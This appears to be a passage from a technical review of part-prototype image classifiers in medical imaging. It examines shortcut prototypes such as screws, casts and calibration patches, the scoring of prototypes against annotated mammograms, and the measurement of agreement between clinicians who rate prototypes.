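Metal is the clearest example. Most of the ten most important prototypes for "abnormal" in MURA showed plates, screws or shoulder prostheses. MURA's label covers any abnormal finding, including hardware, so metal is a correct reason to call an image abnormal. One of the best matches for the prototype of hardware in the hand was an image labelled "normal", which revealed a labelling error. But these prototypes do not help detect a fresh fracture, and in a dataset about fractures alone, relying on the same screws would be a shortcut.

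Casts were a shortcut of this kind in the ANKLE data. One prototype for "fracture" showed casts and splints, which are there because a doctor has already found the injury. These X-rays were follow-up images that should have been excluded. A new patient has no cast, so the prototype would contribute nothing to a first diagnosis. It was also slightly impure, since a few images of soft tissue activated it. Such mixtures seem to be common in PIP-Net. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds on the model, says that users frequently meet prototypes that lack conceptual clarity.

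One MURA prototype for "normal" also encoded rotated text, which has no diagnostic meaning. In the HIP data, a prototype from the unlabelled pretraining stage revealed that a few images had text in the upper right corner. Nauta and colleagues point out that such prototypes are useful for checking data, for instance to make sure no patient's name remains on an image.

The hardest prototypes to classify are those that respond to a particular view of the hip. Of the 42 prototypes that counted toward a hip fracture, 20 responded only to this view, which the hospital takes only in the emergency room, for patients who can't move. Immobility is highly correlated with hip fractures, and a doctor would take it into account too. But the doctor already knows that the patient can't move, and may count that fact twice if the model presents the view as evidence from the X-ray.

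### Disabling the unwanted prototypes

Nauta and colleagues disabled the prototypes for two shortcuts by setting their weights on the scoring sheet to zero. The first shortcut was the coloured calibration patches in ISIC. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) had earlier reported these patches in 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones.

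For this dataset they didn't pick out the prototypes by eye. They used existing outlines of the coloured patches and flagged a prototype if at least 20% of the image regions where it appeared overlapped with one. This flagged 43 prototypes. (The paper's counts don't quite agree, because it also says that disabling them reduced the total from 113 to 75, a difference of 38.) To test how much the model relied on the patches, they used malignant images into which the 2021 study had pasted them. The percentages below are the shares of images that the model classified correctly:

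| Test images | Original model | After disabling |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Malignant, unaltered | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, coloured patch pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Benign with coloured patch | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Benign without coloured patch | 95.6% | 93.8% |

The original model missed more than 90% of the cancers when a coloured patch was beside them, which its overall accuracy of 94.1% did not reveal. Disabling the coloured-patch prototypes corrected most of these errors and lowered overall accuracy by 0.6 points. The explanations changed much more than the predictions. The average number of relevant prototypes matched by a benign image with a coloured patch fell from 13.6 to 2.6, so about four-fifths of the explanation had consisted of prototypes for the patch.

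The repair may be incomplete. Pasting in a coloured patch still lowered the cancer detection rate from 69.3% to 65.7%, and the adapted model still did better on benign images with patches than on those without. According to the earlier study, the second difference may arise because patches appear more often beside clearly benign lesions. Some of the remaining prototypes could also still respond weakly to the patches.

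Removing coloured patches from the training data worked less well than disabling PIP-Net's prototypes for them. The 2021 study used an ordinary network, whose detection of malignant lesions fell from 88.6% to 19.1% when coloured patches were pasted in. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues then painted over the patches in the training images with artificial skin and retrained the network. Its detection rate still fell from 83.9% to 51.2%. They suspect that the retrained network reacted unpredictably because its training images no longer contained any patches. PIP-Net may have done better because it was trained on images with patches and had prototypes dedicated to them, but the comparison is loose because the two networks also differ in other ways.

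On the hip data, the group visually identified the 20 prototypes for the emergency-room view and disabled them. The adapted model then abstained on roughly half of the images with that view, giving both classes a score of zero. For these images, the view had been the model's only evidence of a fracture. The paper doesn't report the adapted model's accuracy on the whole HIP test set.

Removing a prototype by setting its weights to zero leaves the other weights unchanged, although training had tuned them to work together. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, measured the resulting loss of accuracy on a bird classifier that they had deliberately trained on images with coloured squares. Each of 31 lay participants removed the prototypes that showed the squares, about 81 on average. Zeroing the weights lowered accuracy by 6.4 points. Donnelly's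 group also calculated a range of weight settings that fit the training data almost equally well. Choosing one that didn't use the unwanted prototypes lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points.

Donnelly and colleagues also tried the method on a ProtoPNet for skin lesions with 21 prototypes. Ten of these either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. For the tenth, the method indicated that no comparably good setting existed without it, and when the group removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. So a model can depend on a prototype that looks irrelevant. The prototype may encode a shortcut, or something useful that isn't obvious from its patches. The group describes this as refinement by non-experts, and a dermatologist might have judged some of the ten differently.

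Another approach retrains the model so that the shortcut doesn't return. In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022), a user marks a bad prototype, and further training penalises any prototype that resembles the marked region. The user can also mark good prototypes for the model to keep. Bontempelli and colleagues consider this especially important when artefacts are everywhere, as in their experiments with COVID-19 X-rays.

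A more recent method does not need a human inspector. Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis*, train one branch of a network to represent the disease and another to represent artefacts, and penalise information the two share. On HAM10000, a public collection of skin images, they report a purity of 0.82 for their prototypes, compared with 0.58 for PIP-Net and 0.52 for ProtoPNet. However, their purity measures whether a prototype's matches belong to the same diagnostic class. A prototype for ISIC's coloured patches would score perfectly, because every image with such a patch is benign. The training also uses no labels for artefacts, so an artefact that predicts the diagnosis well could end up in the disease branch.

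### Selected examples and a single expert

Inspection works well for finding gross errors. Anyone can see that a prototype shows a screw, a cast or a coloured sticker, and the experiments on ISIC confirmed that the visible problem was real. Readers can also form hypotheses from inspection that they could not get from a score, such as that a hip prototype may encode arthritis.

Inspecting a few prototypes provides much weaker evidence that the others are sound. Of the 29 ankle prototypes, Nauta and colleagues individually discuss four that are medically plausible. They chose from the prototypes with the highest weights, which is fairer than choosing the best-looking ones. But they also picked the example images, and the figures omit the lower-weight prototypes, which include the ones without medical relevance.

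In *GRAPE*, Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) show chest X-rays in which their model's strongest match for tuberculosis falls inside the marked lesion. They state in the caption that they selected these images because the model was right. Over the whole test, the strongest match fell inside the lesion in about 12% of cases. For PIP-Net, in the same experiments, the rate was only about 5%, despite an F1 score of 0.96 for classification. These rates come from one disease and a coarse 7 × 7 grid, so they can't stand in for the missing ankle figure, but they do show that it can't be inferred from good accuracy and a few convincing pictures.

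The standard of "medically relevant location" is also easy to meet. A fracture prototype that missed the fracture was explained by arthritis, and a "no fracture" prototype on an intact joint was explained by saying that fractures often end there. Most places on the bones of a hip or ankle are near something that matters to a surgeon, and the study doesn't compare the prototypes with randomly chosen locations. It also doesn't mention blinding, so the surgeon presumably knew which class each prototype supported and could look for a reason that fitted.

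More recent work has started to address the reliance on one person. *Enhancing Interpretability of Vertebrae Fracture Grading using Human-interpretable Prototypes* (2024) had two radiologists answer fixed questions about each prototype. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *CaliDent-Net* that their prototype model for dental X-rays still needs a blinded evaluation by several raters. Reliance on examples is also common outside medicine. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review of explainable AI research, found that one in three papers evaluated explanations with examples alone.

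The ankle model had only 29 prototypes, so a surgeon could have judged every one against a criterion fixed in advance and reported the share that met it. To test the prototype's match with Weber B, surgeons could classify the fractures in a random sample of the X-rays, and the prototype's presence scores could then be compared across the three Weber types.

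## Prototypes scored against annotated images

When experts have marked the lesions in a dataset, a computer can check every prototype against those marks, so nobody has to choose which examples to show. In 2024, Pathak and colleagues did this for ProtoPNet, BRAIxProtoPNet++ and PIP-Net, which they had trained on the CBIS-DDSM mammograms. Their framework measures coherence, the agreement between an explanation and medical knowledge. All three models scored low, but some of the scores are more lenient than they sound and others are stricter, so interpreting them requires knowing how they were calculated.

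### From patches to scores

For each prototype, the calculation starts from the ten training images with the highest presence scores. In each image it takes a square of 130 × 130 pixels at the best match and checks whether the centre of an ROI lies inside. If it does, the patch counts as an example of that ROI's BI-RADS category. The main scores are these:

- Relevance: the share of the prototypes in use for which at least one of the ten patches contains the centre of an ROI.
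- Specialization: the average purity of the relevant prototypes. A prototype's purity is the number of patches in its most common category, divided by ten.
- Coverage: the share of the dataset's 132 lesion categories that are the most common category of at least one relevant prototype.
- Class-specificity: the share of relevant prototypes that have their largest weight for the right class. The right class is the one to which most lesions of the prototype's category belong in the dataset.
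- Localization: the overlap between a prototype's patch and the ROI in test images. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two share divided by the area that they cover together. It is 0 if they don't touch and 1 if they coincide.

If four of a prototype's ten patches centre on masses, one on a calcification and five on normal tissue, the prototype is relevant, since one lesion patch is enough. Its category is "mass" and its purity is 4/10 = 0.4. A prototype with four masses, four calcifications and two patches of normal tissue would also have a purity of 0.4, even though its lesion patches are split evenly between two types and four of the first prototype's five show masses. Purity therefore depends both on how many of a prototype's patches show lesions and on how consistent those lesions are.

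The same prototype has a lower purity at a finer level of the lexicon. If two of its four masses are irregular with spiculated margins and the other two belong to different categories, its purity for the full category is 0.2. The coverage score still counts it as representing irregular spiculated masses, although only two of its ten patches show them. If most such masses in the dataset are malignant, the prototype also counts as class-specific as long as its larger class weight is for "malignant".

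### Results for the three models

The models classified the mammograms almost as well as an ordinary network of the same type. Their AUCs were between 0.75 and 0.79, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary network. The prototypes did much less well. In the table, the numbers after ± are standard deviations over three training runs with different random starting weights:

| Score | ProtoPNet | BRAIxProtoPNet++ | PIP-Net |
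|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes in use | 400 | 400 | 90 ± 83 |
| Relevance | 0.36 ± 0.23 | 0.30 ± 0.07 | 0.28 ± 0.05 |
| Purity: mass or calcification | 0.37 ± 0.02 | 0.22 ± 0.09 | 0.31 ± 0.13 |
| Purity: mass shape | 0.29 ± 0.04 | 0.29 ± 0.07 | 0.35 ± 0.08 |
| Purity: mass margin | 0.34 ± 0.03 | 0.33 ± 0.10 | 0.38 ± 0.04 |
| Purity: calcification morphology | 0.30 ± 0.22 | 0.24 ± 0.06 | 0.32 ± 0.09 |
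| Purity: calcification distribution | 0.24 ± 0.11 | 0.24 ± 0.03 | 0.27 ± 0.09 |
| Coverage | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.25 ± 0.02 | 0.10 ± 0.08 |
| Class-specificity | 0.52 ± 0.05 | 0.61 ± 0.03 | 0.65 ± 0.08 |
| IoU, top prototype | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.07 ± 0.00 |
| IoU, top ten prototypes | 0.13 ± 0.02 | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 0.13 ± 0.01 |

For about two thirds of the prototypes, none of the ten best patches contained the centre of a marked lesion. For the remaining prototypes, typically two to four patches in ten showed the same broad type of lesion. The model with the best coverage represented a quarter of the categories.

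The differences between the models are mostly too small to rank them. ProtoPNet's relevance varied so much that the range within one standard deviation of the mean is 52 to 236 relevant prototypes out of 400. Pathak and colleagues warn that this makes its score less reliable. PIP-Net scored highest on all four descriptors, but it led by only 0.02 to 0.06, and its scores varied by 0.04 to 0.09 between runs. Three runs are too few to confirm a lead that small, although they conclude that PIP-Net is better than the other models at learning particular types of mass or calcification.

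The purity scores are also hard to compare with each other. PIP-Net has a purity of 0.31 for the broad distinction between masses and calcifications but 0.38 for the margins of masses. A single prototype can't have a higher purity for margins than for the broad distinction, because patches that share a type of margin are all masses. The averages for margins and shapes must therefore cover a different set of prototypes, probably only those whose main category is a mass, so the table doesn't show that prototypes are purer at the finer level.

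Average purity also hides how purity varies between prototypes, which matters to a clinician. In one run, PIP-Net had 48 prototypes in use, of which 16 were relevant. If five of those 16 had a purity of 0.8 and the other eleven had 0.1, the average would be 0.32. If each of the 16 showed the same type of lesion in three patches out of ten, the average would be 0.3. The first model would have five prototypes worth naming, and the second would have none. The published spread is between runs, not between prototypes, so it doesn't distinguish these cases.

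Nauta and colleagues used nearly the same purity measure on birds, where PIP-Net with the same type of network scored 0.92. Part of the large drop to 0.31 on mammograms comes from the images themselves. A bird has annotated parts from beak to tail, so a patch almost anywhere on it has a good chance of containing one. Most of a mammogram is unmarked tissue, and every patch that lands there lowers the purity. Purity on birds was almost the same (0.93) for patches from new test images. Pathak's group took all of its patches from the training set, and the ten best matches come from only 0.4% of the training images. The bird result gives some reason to think that using training images doesn't inflate the scores, but weaker matches in new patients could well be less pure.

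### How much of the relevance is chance

Requiring only one hit in ten is a lenient criterion. The paper gives no chance level, but its image and patch sizes allow a rough estimate. A patch covers 16,900 of a mammogram's 1,179,648 pixels, or 1.4%. If each image has one lesion, a randomly placed patch contains the lesion's centre about 1.4% of the time, and a set of ten random patches has at least one hit 13% of the time.

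But lesions lie inside the breast, and much of a mammogram is black background. If the breast fills half of the image and all ten random patches land on it, at least one is a hit 25% of the time. If the breast fills a third of the image, that rises to 36%. The three models scored between 28% and 36%, so their relevance could be close to that of random patches of breast tissue.

This estimate is crude. Some mammograms contain several lesions, which makes chance hits more likely. A real prototype's patches also tend to show similar places. A background prototype's patches will nearly all miss, so the prototypes for breast tissue must hit lesions more often than the overall average. Still, the estimate shows that the relevance score alone is poor evidence that a third of the prototypes are related to lesions.

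Purity is better evidence than relevance. A random set of patches that qualified as relevant would usually contain just one hit, which gives an average purity of about 0.11 or 0.12. The models averaged between 0.22 and 0.37, two to three times as much, so at least some of the relevant prototypes match lesions of the same type more often than chance would explain. A stricter threshold would make relevance more informative too. If five of the ten patches had to contain the centre of a lesion, a random set would qualify less than once in 10,000 times, even if the breast filled only a third of the image. This threshold would exclude any prototype that matches a real sign in only three or four of its ten patches, but a radiologist couldn't name what such a prototype represents anyway.

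### Lesions that do not fit the patch

The fixed patch size affects every score that depends on position, and the localization scores most of all. If a 40 × 40 pixel lesion lies wholly inside the patch, the prototype has found it, but the IoU is only 1,600/16,900, or about 0.09. If a 400 × 400 pixel lesion wholly contains the patch, the IoU is 16,900/160,000, or about 0.11. Only lesions of about the same size as the patch can score high. The top prototype's average IoU of 0.04 to 0.07 therefore doesn't show whether it usually misses the lesion or often finds lesions that are much smaller or larger than the patch.

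Pathak and colleagues compared these results with GMIC, a black-box model for mammograms that proposes six candidate regions per image and had an IoU of 0.05. They argue that part-prototype models locate lesions better, because the IoU with ten prototypes was 0.10 to 0.13. But ten patches have more chances to hit a lesion than six regions, and with a single prototype the models had about the same IoU as GMIC. The calculation also uses the prototypes that contributed most to the true diagnosis. When the model calls a cancer benign, the calculation therefore scores the prototypes that contributed most to "malignant", although a radiologist would want to know what led the model to the wrong answer.

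Relevance and purity avoid part of the size problem because a patch needs to include only the centre of the ROI. But a prototype for spiculated margins should match at the edge of a mass, where the lines radiate. If the mass is more than 130 pixels across, a patch centred on its edge won't reach the middle, so it counts as normal tissue. Likewise, a patch full of calcifications that spread through a whole segment of the breast may miss the centre of the group. The framework is therefore biased against prototypes for margins and distributions, two of the four descriptors it scores.

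Scoring the patch can also credit a prototype with a lesion that it didn't match. ProtoPNet's own display would outline a region with about one fourteenth of the patch's area, so the centre of a lesion can lie inside the patch but well outside the region that the model matched. Pathak and colleagues list the effect of the display method as a question for later work.

The ROIs are approximate as well. CBIS-DDSM is a revision of DDSM, an older collection of scanned film mammograms whose marks gave only the general position of each lesion. Lee, Gimenez and colleagues (2017) describe the revision in *A curated mammography data set for use in computer-aided detection and diagnosis*. A mammographer reviewed questionable cases, and the team removed 339 images in which the supposed mass was not clearly visible. Outlining every remaining mass by hand would have taken too long, so the team used an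 algorithm to refine the old marks.

Lee and colleagues then compared the refined outlines with a radiologist's drawings in 118 images, using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. It averaged 0.79 for the refined outlines and 0.40 for the original marks, or IoUs of roughly 0.65 and 0.25. So even a radiologist's careful drawing would fall well short of a perfect localization score for masses. The problem is worse for calcifications, which kept their original marks because Lee and colleagues refined only the masses. A prototype could cover a group of calcifications exactly and still overlap poorly with the ROI.

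### Too many categories, and only two classes

A coverage of 0.25 means that 99 of the 132 categories have no prototype. This gap may be less serious than it sounds, because the 132 categories come from combining every descriptor in the dataset. CBIS-DDSM has 70 categories of mass, whereas the 2013 BI-RADS lexicon has only 15 combinations of shape and margin (three shapes and five margins) and the 2025 revision has 16 (four of each). Older terms can account for only some of the difference. Most of it presumably comes from lesions for which a radiologist recorded more than one shape or margin.

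Many of these categories must be rare. The training set counts that Lee and colleagues give add up to 748 masses and 856 calcifications, or about 12 lesions per category. Even if every lesion appears in both standard views of the breast, the average is 24 marked regions per category, and common types such as oval circumscribed masses probably have far more than that. A category with fewer than ten training images can't fill a prototype's top ten, so its prototype could never be pure. A model is also unlikely to learn a prototype for a type of lesion that occurs in three images.

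Coverage also depends on the number of prototypes. PIP-Net's run with 16 relevant prototypes could have covered at most 16 categories (12%), and it covered ten (about 8%). BRAIxProtoPNet++ had the best coverage, with 33 categories in a run with 135 relevant prototypes, but it also gives users the most prototypes to read.

The choice of level has an even larger effect. A model with one prototype for masses and one for calcifications covers 100% of the lexicon at the top level and at most 2 of 132 categories at the bottom. The score might be more useful if it weighted each category by the number of patients who have it, or counted only the categories that change a radiologist's decision. Either change would show whether the missing 99 categories matter. If each contains only a few lesions, the score makes the gap look much more serious than it is.

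Class-specificity is hard to interpret because there are only two classes. ProtoPNet and BRAIxProtoPNet++ assign half of their prototypes to each class in advance, so about half would agree with the right class by chance if the assignments were unrelated to the lesions the prototypes later matched. ProtoPNet's score of 0.52 is hardly better than that. BRAIxProtoPNet++ (0.61) and PIP-Net (0.65) do somewhat better, but at least a third of their relevant prototypes still count toward the wrong diagnosis. Pathak and colleagues summarise these results as showing that most relevant prototypes are associated with the correct class, which is true but makes the results sound stronger than they are.

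A perfect score wouldn't necessarily satisfy a radiologist either. If 30% of the lesions in a category are malignant, a prototype for that category passes only if it counts toward "benign", because most of the lesions are benign. But a radiologist would order a biopsy for such a lesion, since 30% is far above the 2% threshold for biopsy. The majority class in a dataset is a poor guide to what a finding means in practice, especially in CBIS-DDSM, where about 41% of the training lesions are malignant.

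### Polyps and chest X-rays

The 2024 scores come from one dataset of scanned films. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Prototype Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), from Eindhoven University of Technology, compared learned prototypes with boxes that physicians drew on mammograms and images of colorectal polyps. It reports a mean IoU of 0.25 ± 0.29 and concludes that the prototypes visually correspond to clinically relevant regions.

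An IoU of 0.25 is several times what Pathak's group found for the top prototype. It is also about as good as the agreement between the original DDSM marks and a radiologist's drawings, so it is better than it sounds. But the spread is larger than the mean. If this is the spread across images, as seems likely, the typical image did not score 0.25. For example, if 58% of the images scored 0 and the other 42% scored 0.6, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.30. Such a model would find the lesion well in some patients and miss it completely in others. The mean also combines mammograms with polyp images, and a polyp that fills much of the image is much easier to overlap with than a small breast lesion.

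The Eindhoven group also tried to link its prototypes to written descriptions of polyps. A successful link would show which of a polyp's features a prototype encodes, while a box shows only where the polyp is. The study lists this link and spatial accuracy as remaining challenges.

*PiPViT* (2025) scored prototypes in retinal scans against boxes around drusen, which are yellow deposits beneath the retina. In brain scans, an atlas of named regions can replace hand-drawn marks.

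Prototypes could also be tested on chest X-rays, because radiologists have outlined ten kinds of finding in CheXlocalize, a public set of 668 test images. Wienholt and colleagues used it to evaluate MedicalPatchNet, their classifier without prototypes, and also trained ProtoPNet and PIP-Net on the same data. ProtoPNet's average AUC over 14 labels was 0.502, no better than guessing. PIP-Net produced usable predictions for only two labels, "No Finding" (0.84) and "Support Devices" (0.61). Wienholt's group left both models out of the localization comparison, reasoning that the location of a match means nothing if the model can't recognise the disease.

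This is weak evidence against part-prototype models in general. Wienholt and colleagues were proposing a rival model, and they ran the prototype models with the default settings of the public code, which were chosen for photographs with one correct label. A chest X-ray often shows several findings at once. In ProtoPNet, a patch that supports one class counts against the others, even when the patient has both conditions. PIP-Net's training also makes the classes compete. XProtoNet avoids this conflict by treating each disease separately, but Wienholt's group could not test it because its code was not public. The failure still shows that a design that works on fractures or mammograms may need substantial changes for other types of images. PIP-Net also did best on the label "No Finding", which has no lesion for a prototype to display.

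The hit rate is the share of cases in which a method's most highlighted pixel falls inside the radiologists' outline. Among the other methods, it averaged 0.49 for MedicalPatchNet and 0.38 for Grad-CAM, a common way of making heat maps. A radiologist who marked the same findings averaged 0.81, but scored only 0.51 for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and 0.56 for the broad category of lung opacity. For these diffuse findings, the radiologist's point fell outside the other radiologists' outlines almost half the time, so a prototype that misses the outline isn't necessarily wrong.

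Lesion size also affected MedicalPatchNet's scores. Its hit rate was 1.00 for lung lesions larger than the median and 0.23 for smaller ones, and its mean IoU fell from 0.206 to 0.005. There were few lung lesions, but the same pattern held for nearly every finding. Breast lesions are often small compared with the whole mammogram, so some of the low scores in Pathak's study would probably have occurred with any explanation method.

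The choice of cases even changed the ranking. When the mean IoU covered only images that contained the finding and in which the method highlighted something, Grad-CAM scored 0.227 and MedicalPatchNet 0.168. When it also included missed findings and false alarms, MedicalPatchNet scored higher, 0.069 to 0.052. CBIS-DDSM can't provide this second kind of test because all of its images contain a lesion, so Pathak's scores would not penalize a prototype that matched something suspicious-looking in every healthy breast.

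### Signs that nobody has marked

Annotations test place most directly of the four senses of correspondence, and they test content only to the extent that the lexicon has terms for it. Purity can establish that a prototype's patches mostly contain spiculated masses. But the spicules occur together with the masses' bright centres, so a prototype can have high purity even if its vector encodes the centres and ignores the spicules.

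Class-specificity, the measure of a prototype's role, checks only whether the largest weight is on the expected side, not whether the marked lesion caused the match. In a thought experiment by Wienholt and colleagues, every X-ray with a fracture carries the marker "R", every other X-ray carries "L", and a network uses only the markers. One explanation method correctly highlights the marker. Another highlights bones at random and sometimes hits the fracture, so it gets the better localization score although it explains nothing. A prototype for the marker should score zero when the test is for clinical concepts, but a prototype whose patches happen to lie near lesions can score above zero by chance, as the random method does.

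Annotations can't test whether clinicians would agree on a name for a prototype. The framework's categories are the labels of the marked lesions, and no clinician has looked at the patches and agreed that they belong together. Pathak and colleagues suggest that before a model goes into use, clinicians study all the prototypes, discuss what they mean and give each one a name and a description, which they could then correct in everyday work.

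The most basic limit of these scores is that a prototype can score well only if it matches something an annotator marked. Nauta and colleagues found this with birds, where some prototypes seemed to encode "tree leaves" or anything bright blue. A person would recognise these as clear concepts, but they lower the purity because they match no annotated part. In CBIS-DDSM, the experts marked masses and calcifications. Thickened skin and a nipple that has turned inward can also be signs of breast cancer, and dense breast tissue is a known risk factor, but a prototype that consistently encoded one of these would count as irrelevant, just like a prototype for the black background.

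The models' relevance scores could therefore be too high, because one chance match is enough for a prototype to count as relevant, or too low, because a prototype that encodes a genuine sign counts as irrelevant if the sign wasn't annotated. It is unknown how many of the prototypes scored as irrelevant encode such signs. Pathak and colleagues saw normal tissue, edges and background among the prototypes they displayed, so many of them are probably irrelevant, but a sign like thickened skin lies at the edge of the breast and would be easy to mistake for background.

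## Clinicians' ratings and how their agreement is measured

A radiologist can recognise thickened skin in a prototype even if nobody marked it in the dataset, so clinicians' ratings can include signs that a score based on annotations misses. However, the result depends on which clinicians the researchers ask. A single trauma surgeon reviewed the ankle and hip prototypes, so nobody knows whether a colleague would have accepted the same ones. With two or more raters, researchers can calculate inter-rater agreement, which measures how similarly the raters judge the same prototypes.

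### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of prototypes on which two clinicians give the same answer. Suppose two clinicians each accept or reject 20 prototypes. Both accept 17, both reject 1, and each rejects one that the other accepts. They agree on 18 of 20, so their percent agreement is 90%.

That figure is high partly because both clinicians accept nearly everything. Each accepts 18 of the 20, or 90%. If they had decided at random but at the same rates, they would both accept a prototype 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the time and both reject it 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the time. Chance alone would therefore produce an agreement of 0.82. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

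κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance, and negative for agreement below that level. If the two clinicians had both accepted nine prototypes, both rejected nine and split on two, their raw agreement would still be 0.90, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80. So kappa can be low even when clinicians rarely disagree, because there may be too few bad prototypes to test whether they would reject the same ones.

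Kappa is also unstable with so few prototypes. If one clinician in the first example changes a single answer to join the other in rejecting a disputed prototype, kappa rises from 0.44 to 0.77. If the clinician instead accepts the prototype that both had rejected, kappa falls to −0.07. Many medical part-prototype models have only a few dozen prototypes, so their kappa values mean little without a confidence interval.

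The gap between raw and corrected agreement is large in practice too. In *PathoGaze1.0* (2025), ten pathologists diagnosed the same 60 lymph node slides. Pairs of pathologists agreed on 75.7% of the diagnoses, with a mean kappa of 0.555. On normal slides and slides with large metastases, kappa was 0.770. On normal slides and slides with small metastases, it was only 0.382, although the pathologists still agreed 73.3% of the time. Pathologists diagnose whole slides every day, but they are less used to judging a small patch picked out by a computer.

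Plain kappa treats ratings of 5 and 6 as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 6. For graded ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) instead, which is the share of the total variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the prototypes. The rest comes from differences between the raters and from noise.

There are several versions of the ICC. Suppose one radiologist rates five prototypes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another rates them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The ICC for consistency is 1 because it ignores the constant one-point gap. The ICC for absolute agreement includes the gap and is 0.83. Researchers can also calculate the ICC for a single rater or for the average of all raters. The average is more reliable, so an ICC of 0.80 for the average of two raters corresponds to about 0.67 for a single rater.

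Raters may not use the grades in the same way. Radiologists checking suggested labels for the *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) could answer "agree all", "agree mostly" or "disagree". They didn't distinguish consistently between the last two, so the researchers merged them. Kappa on the resulting two-point scale was 0.622, which is substantial agreement by a common rule of thumb.

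The standard deviation of the ratings is easier to calculate. On a scale from 0 to 3, ratings of 3, 3 and 2 have a standard deviation of 0.47, and ratings of 3, 3 and 0 have one of 1.41. Averaging the standard deviations over the prototypes gives a single measure of disagreement, but it doesn't correct for chance. If three pathologists rated every prototype 2, the average would be a perfect 0, even though their ratings didn't distinguish good prototypes from bad ones.

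### Two radiologists and 35 brain prototypes

In *PIPNet3D*, De Santi, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) adapted PIP-Net to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition using three-dimensional MRI scans of the brain. They trained five models on different divisions of 550 scans, 243 of them from patients with Alzheimer's. The models had between 4 and 11 prototypes each, 35 in total. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for the two classes, was 82%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network of the same type.

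Two radiologists at the University Hospital of Marburg judged all 35 prototypes. For each one, they saw the training scan that matched it most strongly, with the matching volume marked, and a close-up of that volume. They rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree):

- Location: the prototype is in a brain region that Alzheimer's typically affects.
- Pattern: a prototype that counts toward Alzheimer's shows something abnormal, and a prototype that counts toward normal shows nothing pathological.
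- Classification: the model's prediction from this volume is correct.

A further question, which the radiologists answered in their own words, asked which clues in the volume spoke for or against each diagnosis.

De Santi and colleagues averaged the two radiologists' ratings and called a prototype coherent if the average was at least 3.5. The coherence figures below are averages over the five models:

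| Statement | ICC | Coherent, all prototypes | Coherent, normal class | Coherent, Alzheimer's class | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 3.5 |
| Pattern | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 4.5 |
| Classification | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 4.5 |

De Santi's group describes the ICCs as showing good reliability but doesn't state which version of the ICC it used or give confidence intervals. With 35 prototypes, a rough 95% interval around 0.80 runs from 0.64 to 0.89. If the reported ICCs are for the average of both radiologists' ratings, those for a single radiologist would be about 0.67, 0.61 and 0.74. Even so, the two radiologists clearly agreed far more than chance would explain. No other study of medical prototypes discussed here documents its raters' agreement as thoroughly.

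The coherence figure for location is weaker than it looks because a prototype passes with an average rating of 3.5, the exact middle of the scale. A 3 from one radiologist and a 4 from the other is enough, as is a 1 and a 6. The median rating for location is also 3.5, and the results for the individual models imply that 25 of the 35 prototypes passed. If 3.5 is the median of the 35 averaged ratings, at most 17 prototypes scored above it, so at least eight of those that passed scored exactly 3.5. Requiring more than 3.5 would then have reduced the share of coherent locations from 71% to 49% or less.

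Most of the badly placed prototypes counted toward the normal class. By the same measure, 10 of the 18 normal prototypes passed on location, compared with 15 of the 17 for Alzheimer's. De Santi and colleagues suggest that this may be because PIP-Net has to find evidence for every class, including the normal one. A radiologist would rule out Alzheimer's by checking that the regions it usually damages are intact, because healthy tissue elsewhere in the brain doesn't rule it out.

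The pattern statement doesn't detect this problem, because a normal prototype satisfies it as long as nothing in the volume looks diseased, and almost any piece of healthy brain would qualify. The 0.93 for normal prototypes is much less impressive than the 0.77 for Alzheimer's prototypes, where the radiologists had to see an abnormality. Of the 17 Alzheimer's prototypes, 14 met that harder test.

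The radiologists' written comments explain some of the failures. In one normal prototype, both noticed dilated ventricles, which are enlarged fluid-filled spaces in the brain and a possible sign of Alzheimer's. The model was apparently counting a sign of disease as evidence of health. Two Alzheimer's prototypes showed mild signs of disease or none. De Santi and colleagues write that the model's reasoning may be wrong there, or that it may have found a pattern people can't see. The ratings can't show which explanation is right, because clinicians can only confirm signs they already know.

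#### What a brain atlas adds

De Santi's group also compared the prototypes with CerebrA, an atlas that assigns each point of a standard brain to a named region. Their first measure, prototype brain entropy, describes how many regions a prototype's volume covers. They count the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) in each region and convert the counts to shares q. The entropy is H = −Σ q log q, which is 0 if the whole volume lies in one region and rises as the volume spreads over more regions.

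The average entropy was 3.1, which equals an even spread over eight or nine regions if the logarithm has base 2, or about 22 if it is natural. A typical prototype therefore spans several regions, although De Santi and colleagues call the entropy small. The shape of the volume is probably part of the reason, since a box around a thin, curved structure such as the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's, must also include neighbouring regions. This makes the location ratings harder to interpret, because a radiologist may accept a prototype when just one of the many regions in the box is typical of the disease.

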